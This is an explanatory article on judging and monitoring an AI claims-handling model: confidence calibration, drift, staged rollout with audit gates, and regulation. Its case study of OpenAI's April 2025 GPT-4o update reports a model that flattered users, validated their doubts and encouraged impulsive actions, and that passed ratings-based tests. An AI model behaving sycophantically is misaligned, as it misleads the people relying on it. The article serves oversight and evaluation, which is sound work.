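Not every customer can use all five. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) tested 27 methods, and 16 of them required access to the model's internal workings, such as token probabilities. An insurer that reaches a closed model through an API may only be able to use the percentages the model states and the agreement between repeated runs. Running each case ten times multiplies the cost, and a model that misreads a policy exclusion may well misread it every time.

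### Separating right answers from wrong ones

The AUC here is the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared stated confidence percentages with token probabilities for five open models with seven to nine billion parameters. *The First Token Knows* (2026) added agreement among repeated answers to this comparison, using three models of similar size. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tested a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, and error predictors based on its internal activity. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, studied tool-using agents and trained a predictor on the token probabilities from the whole run.

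| AUC | Stated percentage | Token probabilities | Agreement | Error predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kang | 0.70 | 0.55–0.76 | | |
| *The First Token Knows* | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.79 | |
| *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* | 0.55 | 0.70 | | 0.62–0.84 |
| Zhang and colleagues, short factual questions | 0.66 | 0.69–0.70 | | 0.73–0.75 |
| Zhang and colleagues, expert science questions | 0.59 | 0.61–0.65 | | 0.70–0.71 |

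Stated percentages are usually the weakest source of confidence scores in these tests. Even at an AUC of 0.70, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in three out of ten pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The wide range for token probabilities in the first row comes from one set of answers and labels. Kim and Kang changed only the text before the answer when they read its probability. Token probabilities did better than stated percentages when Kim and Kang read them in the prompt that had produced the answer, and worse when they read them after a bare question. An insurer therefore has to compare the sources in its own setup.

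Agreement has no clear advantage either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 expert science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated percentages), but stated percentages were better for choosing which answers to accept. With only 50 questions, either result could be due to chance.

Agents are harder to judge, because one that looks up the wrong policy at the start may still be very sure of its last step. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asked a small agent at every step how likely it was to complete its task. Its predictions had an AUC of 0.46 to 0.58 across three simulated environments. Training that rewarded accurate predictions raised this to between 0.68 and 0.85. However, a formula using only the step number and output length scored 0.79 to 0.86, and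 did better than the trained agent in two of the three environments. In live runs, the trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A claims agent with this ability might flag a difficult burst-pipe claim but not notice that it had mishandled an easy one.

A model's stated probabilities can also be much too high and still rank its answers usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to resolve.

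### Measuring calibration

Confidence is calibrated if the model is right on 90% of the claims to which it gives 90%, and so on for every other value. Suppose the insurer has labels for 1,000 of the model's decisions:

| Confidence | Claims | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 600 | 98% | 582 | 97% | 1 point |
| 80–95% | 300 | 90% | 270 | 90% | 0 |
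| Below 80% | 100 | 62% | 68 | 68% | 6 points |
| All | 1,000 | 92% | 920 | 92% | 0 |

The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of claims:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × | accuracyᵦ − mean confidenceᵦ |

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of claims in band *b* and *N* is the total. The result is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 6, or 1.2 percentage points. This figure depends partly on where the analysts draw the bands.

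The Brier score needs no bands. If *c*ᵢ is the confidence in decision *i*, and *z*ᵢ is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, then

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*c*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)²

A lower score is better, and a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns. If each claim's confidence equals the mean for its band, the score in the example is about 0.067.

Suppose another model makes the same decisions but gives every claim a confidence of 92%. Its ECE is zero, the best possible score, but its confidence is no help in choosing which claims to check. Its Brier score is 0.074, slightly worse than the first model's, because the Brier score also improves when a model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

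Recent models vary widely in how reliable their stated confidence is. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Lower scores are better, and guessing among the four options while always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was less well calibrated than Google's previous generation. An insurer therefore can't assume that a newer model's confidence is more reliable.

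Good overall calibration can hide a serious fault with one type of claim. Suppose 40 of the 600 claims with confidence above 95% concern water damage, and the model gets 12 of those wrong. It is right on 70% of them, despite a confidence of about 98%. The other 560 claims contain six errors, so the gap between confidence and accuracy across all 600 is still just one point. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in image classifiers in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. Adjusting confidence to match overall accuracy left the classifiers overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. An insurer that approves 90% of claims should check calibration separately for approvals and refusals, and for each type of claim.

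Two versions of a model can differ in ECE only because they differ in accuracy. If both give 98% confidence to every claim, and one is right on 90% of claims and the other on 95%, their ECEs are eight points and three points. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found that adjusting for accuracy often reversed which of two models seemed better calibrated. One of their remedies is to compare the models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong.

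*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Luis Sánchez, 2026) reports the test closest to claims work. Sánchez had agents answer 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, three times each. In one condition the agents' folder held only the documents they needed, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones. The table includes only answers that came with a stated confidence, and the means come from his published bands.

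| Model | Folder | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant documents only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Irrelevant documents added | 97.7% | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant documents only | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Irrelevant documents added | 88.2% | 80.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence in every answer in the first condition, so its confidence was of little use for choosing which answers to check. The true gaps may be smaller than the measured ones because the grading software rejected some correct answers that used unexpected wording.

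### Sending uncertain claims to people

The usual routing rule is to let the model decide when its confidence is at or above a threshold τ, and otherwise to send the claim to a person. The idea of an optimal rule for rejecting doubtful cases goes back to Chow in 1970, according to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026). Two quantities describe the result, given here in the form used by *GLiDE* (2026):

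coverage(τ) = claims with confidence of at least τ / all claims

risk(τ) = wrong decisions among those claims / number of those claims

Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. The 1,000 labelled claims provide three points on it:

| Threshold | Coverage | Risk | Model's errors per 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 3.0% | 180 |
| 80% | 90% | 5.3% | 480 |
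| None | 100% | 8.0% | 800 |

A model's error rate can fall steeply as its confidence rises. The model in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) got 7.3% of 1,218 test questions wrong. The error rate was 2.6% among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, and the top 35% (427 answers) contained no errors. By the rule of three, the true error rate for that top group could still be as high as 0.7%.

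Routing depends on how reliable the most confident answers are, which neither the AUC nor the ECE measures directly. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) calculated how many answers to medical image questions a hospital could accept automatically while keeping a statistical guarantee on errors. Two confidence scores had almost the same AUC, 0.627 and 0.625, but the hospital could accept 2.1% of answers with the first and 7.1% with the second. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an average calibration error of 12 points, but at the highest confidence level GPT-5.2's error was 0.8 points and Gemini's was 12.

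*READY or Not* (2026) points out that the curve also leaves out what happens to the claims that go to people. With a threshold of 80%, clerks receive 1,000 of the month's 10,000 claims. If they get 7% of them wrong, their 70 errors and the model's 480 on the remaining claims add up to 550. But the claims that the model finds difficult may be difficult for clerks too. If clerks get 25% wrong, the total is 730, not much better than the 800 errors the model would make alone.

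### Estimating accuracy without labels

If confidence is calibrated, its average is an estimate of accuracy. An insurer whose model has a mean confidence of 92% this month would expect 92% of the decisions to be right. A variant called difference of confidences allows for a model that is always too sure of itself by tracking only the change:

estimated accuracy = old accuracy + (new mean confidence − old mean confidence)

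Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method called average thresholded confidence, or ATC:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled cases.
2. Find the threshold *t* for which the share of those cases with confidence below *t* equals that error rate.
3. On new, unlabelled cases, take the share with confidence below *t* as the estimated error rate.

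The model got 80 of the 1,000 labelled claims wrong, or 8%. If its 80 least confident decisions are those with confidence below 75%, then *t* is 75%. If 11% of June's claims fall below 75%, ATC estimates an error rate of 11%. The method requires only that the share of decisions below *t* continues to match the share that are wrong. The decisions below *t* need not be the wrong ones, and in the example most of them are right.

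Garg and colleagues tested this on images and text that differed from the labelled data in various ways. The table gives the average error of each estimate, in percentage points of accuracy, after a standard calibration step.

| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
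| CIFAR-10 images with added noise or blur | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things, unfamiliar kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

ATC did best in all five rows, but it was off by 11 points when familiar categories contained kinds of animal or plant that were not in the model's training data. An insurer could have the same problem when it files claims for a new type of electric bicycle under its existing "theft" category.

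Li and colleagues later tested the methods on 197 changes in image data. ATC's average error was 4.4 points, against 7.3 for calibrated average confidence and 10.4 for difference of confidences. Setting a separate threshold for each class reduced ATC's error to 3.5 points. When the new data contained only the two rarest classes, the standard methods were off by 27 points on average, and class-specific versions by 22. An estimate that is off by four points would be useful if a model's accuracy might have fallen by 20 points, but not if its error rate may have risen from 1% to 2%.

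Most of this evidence concerns image classifiers, but Luis Sánchez's results allow a rough check on language models that state their own confidence. When he added irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by four points and its mean confidence by 0.8. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell by nine points and its mean confidence by 3.6. Difference of confidences would have detected about a fifth of the first decline in accuracy and two-fifths of the second.

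### A rule change that confidence cannot reveal

Suppose the model's mean confidence and accuracy on approve-or-refuse claims are both 92%. A court ruling then reverses the correct answer for 10% of claims in every confidence band, regardless of whether the model previously got them right. This is concept drift, since the claims look the same as before.

Of 10,000 claims, the ruling affects 1,000. The model would have been right on 920 of those and is now wrong on them, while its 80 mistakes become correct. Its new accuracy is

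0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 8% = 83.6%

The number of wrong decisions has more than doubled, from 800 to 1,640. The model receives the same files and gives the same answers with the same confidence, so average confidence still puts accuracy at 92%. ATC gives the same estimate because the share of claims below its threshold has not changed.

Accuracy falls most on the claims where the model is most confident. Above 95% confidence, it falls from 97% to 87.6%, so if the insurer automates claims above that threshold, errors among 6,000 automated claims rise from 180 to 744. Below 80% confidence, accuracy falls only from 68% to 64.4%, so a manager who tracked how often clerks disagreed with the model on these claims would see little change.

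As with the drift detectors that use only files and outputs, a better formula would not help, because the data are the same with or without the ruling, even when they include confidence figures. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions, accuracy on new data can be determined only if the old labelled data and the new inputs together fix P(*y*|*x*), the probability of each correct answer for a given case. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods of this kind commonly assume that P(*y*|*x*) has not changed, an assumption the ruling violates.

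The difficulty remains even when the inputs change. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 claims used to lack a receipt, and all of those were fraudulent. Of the 900 with receipts, 50 were fraudulent. The model refuses claims without receipts and approves the rest, so it made 50 errors. Next month, 200 claims in 1,000 lack a receipt. If claims with receipts are as likely to be fraudulent as before, the model makes about 44 errors among the remaining 800. But if fraud has doubled and a third of fraudulent claims still include receipts, 300 claims are fraudulent and the model approves 100 of them. The insurer's files could be the same in both cases. Garg and colleagues use a more mathematical version of this example to show that no single method can be right under both explanations.

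*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the main model's answers with those of a more general model, because changes in the data can amplify the main model's biases. This can correct misplaced confidence, but a second model that also lacks information about the ruling will make the same mistakes on the affected claims.

New labels would reveal the problem quickly. An assessor who applied the new rule to a random sample of 200 claims would find about 33 errors instead of 16.

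### What a change in confidence can mean

Suppose mean confidence falls from 92% to 89% in a month. The claims may have become harder, the supplier may have updated the model, or someone at the desk may have changed the prompt. The insurer can first recalculate the average using last month's mix of claim types. If the fall disappears, a change in the mix caused it. The insurer can also rerun its probe set, whose files never change. If confidence in those claims has fallen too, the cause is the model or its instructions. If neither check explains the fall, something within the claim types may have changed, such as the quality of the photographs.

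The prompt can greatly change a model's measured confidence. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the average token probability of the same answers was 15% after a bare question and 73% in the prompt that had produced them. The probability was usually below the models' accuracy with the bare question and always above it with the original prompt.

Rising confidence doesn't necessarily mean better performance. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools which return noisy evidence, such as web search, tend to make agents overconfident. A new version of a model can also reverse the relationship between confidence and success. As training made Hathidara's agent more decisive, its token probabilities became highest on steps that led to failure in two of the three environments, with AUCs of 0.40 and 0.43. An insurer that kept using such a score to decide which claims to automate would tend to choose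 those the model was more likely to get wrong.

The share of claims with low confidence can still serve as an alarm. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) tracked how many cases fell in a classifier's uncertain region, which caused far fewer false alarms than monitoring the inputs. But *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-ray monitoring, warns that a change can affect confidence without causing errors, or vice versa.

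### Why a pilot's threshold needs resetting

In the pilot, a confidence threshold of 95% let the model decide 60% of claims with an error rate of 3%. If a new version assigns 98% confidence to nearly everything, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Luis Sánchez's test, the same threshold will let it decide nearly every claim. The error rate among automated claims would rise towards 8%, even if the new version makes the same decisions as the old one.

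A change in the claims can have a similar effect. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes training that reduced calibration error from 17.6 points to 9.7 on questions like those in the training data. The error remained higher on other kinds of question, where it fell from 30.5 to 18.2.

Trained error predictors may be especially unreliable when the questions change. According to *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026), those that take the question as input learn which kinds of question are easy, and this doesn't transfer to a different mix of questions. Average token probabilities predicted errors about as well as these predictors on familiar questions and much better on new ones. Zhang and colleagues' predictor uses token probabilities from the agent's run instead of the question, which may be why a version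 trained on several datasets stayed well calibrated on an unfamiliar one.

For each case, conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%, on average over cases. The guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Drift breaks that condition, and *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a shift between the labelled and new data invalidates this kind of guarantee.

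The insurer should therefore label a new random sample whenever the model, prompt, reasoning setting or tools change, and after any large change in the claims or the rules. It can then redraw the risk–coverage curve and choose the threshold again. The sample has to be fairly large, because even with 600 automated claims, 18 errors give an error rate of 3% with a 95% interval from 1.9% to 4.7%. If the insurer tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the fewest errors, that threshold's low error rate may be partly luck, so the insurer should check it on separate claims.

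## Deciding whether to give the model more cases

Suppose the model has decided 500 windscreen claims a month in a two-month pilot and got about 1% of them wrong. The managers now want it to decide thousands of claims of several types. The pilot is good evidence of how well the model decides those windscreen claims under pilot conditions, but wider use would change both the claims and the conditions.

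### Why a good pilot may not carry over

Managers usually start a pilot with easy cases, because mistakes on those do less harm. In the earlier example with three claim types, the model got 1% of windscreen claims wrong but 3.1% of all claims, because water damage claims were much harder. A pilot can also be easy because someone has tidied the files. Agents in Luis Sánchez's test did worse when their folder contained irrelevant documents.

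Clerks who have seen several hundred correct decisions also have less reason to look for mistakes. If the model is wrong on 5% of claims and clerks catch 80% of those errors, 1% of final decisions are wrong. If they later catch only 30%, 3.5% of final decisions are wrong, even though the model hasn't changed. The evidence that reviewers catch fewer errors over months is indirect. The closest measurement is that doctors working without AI detected fewer adenomas after their clinics adopted it, though the fall may have had other causes.

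Reviewers have less time for each case as volume grows. Two assessors with 250 hours a month between them can spend 30 minutes on each of 500 claims, but only three minutes on each of 5,000. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops named this as a barrier to monitoring and asked how human grading should work alongside model graders.

A fault in the model also repeats across all the claims it handles, whereas a clerk who misreads a new policy exclusion makes mistakes only on her own. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month of a fault that makes the model wrong on 20% of claims. This adds only 0.2 percentage points to the long-run error rate, and there is a 97% chance that the fault will not occur during a three-month pilot. But if it occurs in a month with 5,000 claims, it causes 1,000 wrong decisions. Adding more claims to the pilot would not make the fault more likely to appear, because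 that depends on how many months the pilot runs. Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 similarly stayed small for weeks, then grew suddenly after a routine change.

Finally, people adapt to the model as it takes on more cases. Few repair shops will notice a pilot, but once the model decides every windscreen claim, they can learn by trial and error which invoices it approves. In OpenAI's replay study, differences between old and new conversations, together with chance, made forecasts wrong by a factor of up to about 2.5 within three weeks of GPT-5.4's release.

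### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the model gets more authority one step at a time. A gate is a written rule, agreed in advance, for what the evidence must show before the next step. The claims desk could use these stages:

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Stop if | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case replay | Error rates on recent closed claims, by claim type, no worse than the clerks' | The model does badly on a claim type it is meant to handle, or tries to pay without authority | None needed, since no customer is affected |
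| Shadow mode | Similar results on live claims, including incomplete files and busy days | Live results are clearly worse than the replay | Disconnect the model from the live feed |
| Advice with full human review | Clerks who see the advice decide at least as well as clerks who don't, and catch planted errors | Final decisions get worse, or clerks miss many planted errors | Hide the recommendations |
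| Small live share | A random audit finds an acceptable error rate | The audit crosses a preset limit, or one severe error occurs | Return new claims to clerks and recheck past decisions |
| Wider use | The audit continues to give acceptable results | The same limits as for the small live share | The same, with enough clerks available |

The claims for the small live share should be chosen at random. If clerks choose which claims to hand over, they may keep the difficult ones, and the pilot will again test the model on easy claims.

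Rollback requires a way to turn the model off and enough staff to take over its cases. If a clerk decides 500 claims a month, taking back 4,500 a month from the model requires nine clerks who still know the work. An insurer that has moved those clerks to other jobs can turn the model off but cannot process the claims. When the new model replaces an older one, the insurer also needs to know how long the supplier will keep the old version available.

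In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar sequence on a simulated robot that handles objects. They ran six rounds of software upgrades, each with 15 random starting conditions. Installing every upgrade immediately gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. Staging the upgrades gave a slightly lower success rate of 67.4%, with no unsafe activations. The shadow stage revealed 40% of the faults that earlier isolated tests had missed.

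The researchers designed both the faults and the checks, and a robot is very different from a claims desk, so an insurer should not expect similar percentages. Still, when performance drifted after an upgrade, rollback failed in about one in five scenarios (it worked in 79.8%), so the claims desk should rehearse its own rollback.

### Why daily checks mislead

Once the model is live, managers will want to check the results every morning and act on the first significant difference, which makes false findings more likely. If the model is exactly as accurate as the clerks, one test at the 5% level at the end of the month has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. Testing the accumulated results on each of 20 working days and stopping at the first significant difference raises that chance to about 25%. It would be 64% if the tests were independent, but they overlap because each day's total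 includes all the earlier days' results. About half of the false findings would favour the model, so managers could give it more cases because of a chance result.

If weekly checks are enough, the managers can use stricter limits early on. The O'Brien-Fleming scheme, a common choice, sets p-value limits of about 0.00005, 0.004, 0.019 and 0.043 for four equally spaced checks, which keeps the total chance of a false finding at 5%. Only a very large difference will end the trial in the first week, and the final check is almost as sensitive as a single test would have been.

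For checks at any time, the insurer can use a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. The managers choose an acceptable error rate, *p*₀, and an unacceptable one, *p*₁. After *k* errors in *n* graded claims, they calculate

*L* = (*p*₁ / *p*₀)ᵏ × ( (1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀) )ⁿ⁻ᵏ

*L* is the probability of these results at the unacceptable rate, *p*₁, divided by their probability at the acceptable rate, *p*₀. If the true rate is *p*₀, the expected value of *L* is 1 however long the test runs. Since *L* is never negative, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, or 5%. By the same reasoning, if the true rate is *p*₁, the chance that *L* ever falls to 1/20 is at most 5%. Both limits hold even if the managers recalculate *L* after every claim.

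Like the drift tests, this calculation assumes that claims are independent. If the model wrongly decided 50 nearly identical claims after a hailstorm, stopping would probably still be sensible, but deciding all 50 correctly would be a poor reason to give it more cases.

### A gate for windscreen claims

Suppose the desk receives 5,000 windscreen claims a month and a lottery gives the model 1,000 of them. The model passes 100 low-confidence claims to clerks and decides the other 900. Nobody reviews those 900 decisions before the insurer acts on them.

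The software picks 300 of the 900 at random for the senior assessor to audit. She grades them mixed in with clerks' decisions on other windscreen claims, without knowing who made each decision. If her standards change or a storm brings unusually difficult claims, the clerks' error rate should rise along with the model's.

The shadow run suggested an error rate of 1%, so the managers set *p*₀ at 1%. They set *p*₁ at 3%, the clerks' own rate on these claims, because they see no reason to expand a system that is no better. Before the stage begins, they write down these rules:

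- Expand to all windscreen claims if *L* is at or below 1/20 and the stage has run for at least a month.
- Stop if *L* reaches 20, or if the model makes a single payment that it has no authority to make.
- Do not expand if the test is still undecided after 600 audited claims.
- After a stop, send new claims to clerks the same day and recheck the model's refusals, because the insurer can still pay those customers.

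Each error multiplies *L* by 3, and each correct decision multiplies it by about 0.98. Five errors in the first 100 audited claims would bring *L* to about 35 and stop the release. Four would bring it to about 11, and the stage would continue.

Suppose the assessor has found three errors in 300 claims by the end of the month. This is the 1% the managers hoped for, but *L* is still 1/16, so they have to wait. If the next 12 audited decisions are all correct, *L* falls just below 1/20 and the model passes.

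After the expansion, the model handles all 5,000 windscreen claims, passing 500 to clerks and deciding the other 4,500 without review. Complaints are a poor guide to its errors, because customers complain about wrong refusals but rarely about wrong payments. If the assessor checks a random 300 of the 4,500 claims, each sampled claim represents 15. Six errors in the sample would therefore give an estimate of 90 wrong decisions a month, of which the complaints file might contain ten.

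The chance that an audit will include an example of a new fault depends on the number of claims audited, not their share of the total. If a fault affected 1% of the model's decisions, an audit of 300 claims would have a 95% chance of including at least one example. The managers may want to cut the audit to 1% of claims, or 45 a month, but that would reduce the chance to 36%. A few hundred randomly chosen claims should also stay with clerks, to provide a current comparison and keep the clerks in practice.

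Passing this gate provides little evidence about how the model handles theft or water damage cases, so each needs its own gate. A new version of the model should also go through the gate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A release process with several stages can still fail if none of them measures the right thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that the company reversed within days.

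The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations on prepared test sets, ran safety evaluations, and had experienced staff talk to the model. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

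Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company relied on favourable test results over a few people's impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

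A larger A/B test would probably not have prevented the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so a more sycophantic model can get better ratings. The same kind of ratings had helped train the update, so the test was not an independent check. The test may also have been too short. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. An insurer that judged its claims model by customer satisfaction would have the same problem, because customers would like a model that pays doubtful claims.

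OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early testing stage for some updates. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good. The claims desk could adopt this last change by letting its senior assessor halt an expansion and explain her reasons afterwards.

### The Epic sepsis model

The GPT-4o fault became obvious within days because so many people were talking to the model, but a weak prediction model can stay in service for years. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, developed a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it before independent researchers published a large test of its accuracy.

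Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) ran that test at the University of Michigan's hospital and reported it in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 given in Epic's documents.

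At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases. An alert is also useful only if doctors learn something new from it. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model, as hospitals are supposed to do before using it. That is a fair point about how a tuned model would perform, but it also means that Epic's published accuracy was not enough reason for a hospital to turn the alerts on. A hospital could have found the problem first by running the model on its own patients without showing the alerts to staff. Sepsis is diagnosed quickly enough that such a test would have labels within weeks.

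When Epic overhauled the model in 2022, it began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before use, and it adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), a Michigan study of the original model, suggests why the timing of onset matters. The study found an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When it counted only predictions made before doctors had started to act on a suspicion of sepsis, the model did about as well as chance. The model's scores had partly reflected what the doctors already suspected. The study didn't test the revised model, so a hospital still needs to test it locally.

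### What written rules require in 2026

Few laws or official guidelines specify what evidence an organisation needs before it gives a model more cases. Most require or recommend monitoring and let the organisation set the limits.

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit. The provider of such a system must actively collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, this includes analysing how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider must base this work on a written monitoring plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation.

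These duties have little practical force yet. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, and the European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. According to a summary by the law firm Cooley, the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. If the Commission publishes the template on the day of its deadline, providers of stand-alone systems will have three months to use it before the rules apply.

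*Article 72* sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require an approval step before wider use. It makes the provider responsible for monitoring, although much of the data may have to come from customers such as the insurer. The Act's high-risk list covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance, so a model that decides windscreen claims would probably fall outside it.

American bank regulators have longer experience with model monitoring, and in April 2026 three of them replaced their 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends outcomes analysis, which means comparing a model's output with what happened. One form is back-testing, in which a bank might find that a model predicted 2% of last year's borrowers would default when 4% did. That would be a reason to adjust or rebuild the model. Each bank sets its own performance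 thresholds.

The regulators also advise banks to consider further analysis and review their existing controls when they extend a model beyond its original use. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. The regulators want critics of a model to have enough independence and standing to force changes. They also advise banks to assess risk across all their models together, because several models that rely on the same data or assumptions can fail at once.

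This guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not a language model that reads loan applications and approves them.

A separate framework from the OCC (2026), one of the three regulators, covers generative and agentic systems under the name "Super Intelligence". It gives bank examiners considerations rather than fixed requirements. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure increase, so a simple rule-based agent that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. The claims desk could likewise require more evidence to raise the model's payment limit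 than to have it draft more letters.

### Proposals to tie autonomy to logged rates

Some developers want to turn such principles into rules that software can check. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, by Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) of the company Brightbeam AI, proposes a shared format for recording work by people and AI agents. The protocol is a public draft, not an established standard.

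Under their proposal, an agent starts in shadow mode. It then moves to a trial mode, in which people review every result, and finally to production, where the organisation's policy determines which results people review. Their example of a promotion rule requires:

- a minimum number of completed tasks
- no critical incidents or policy violations
- override and rejection rates below set limits
- a rate of abstention, or declining to decide, within the expected range
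- approval from named people.

Shahid and colleagues leave the limits to each organisation, because an acceptable rate depends on the work. They also propose recording whether an override kept the agent's decision or replaced it. This separates problems with the agent's writing, such as a clumsy refusal letter that a clerk rewrites, from problems with its decisions, such as a refusal that a clerk overturns by paying the claim.

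Inattentive reviewers can help an agent qualify under such a rule, because they override less and report fewer incidents. Shahid and colleagues warn that reviewers can be rushed, biased or inconsistent, and that overrides are not automatically correct. An insurer could make the rule safer by also requiring clerks to catch a minimum share of planted errors. The minimum number of tasks also matters. By the rule of three, even if reviewers report every incident, a clean record over 300 tasks is compatible with an incident rate of 1%, or 50 incidents a month once the model takes over all 5,000 windscreen claims.
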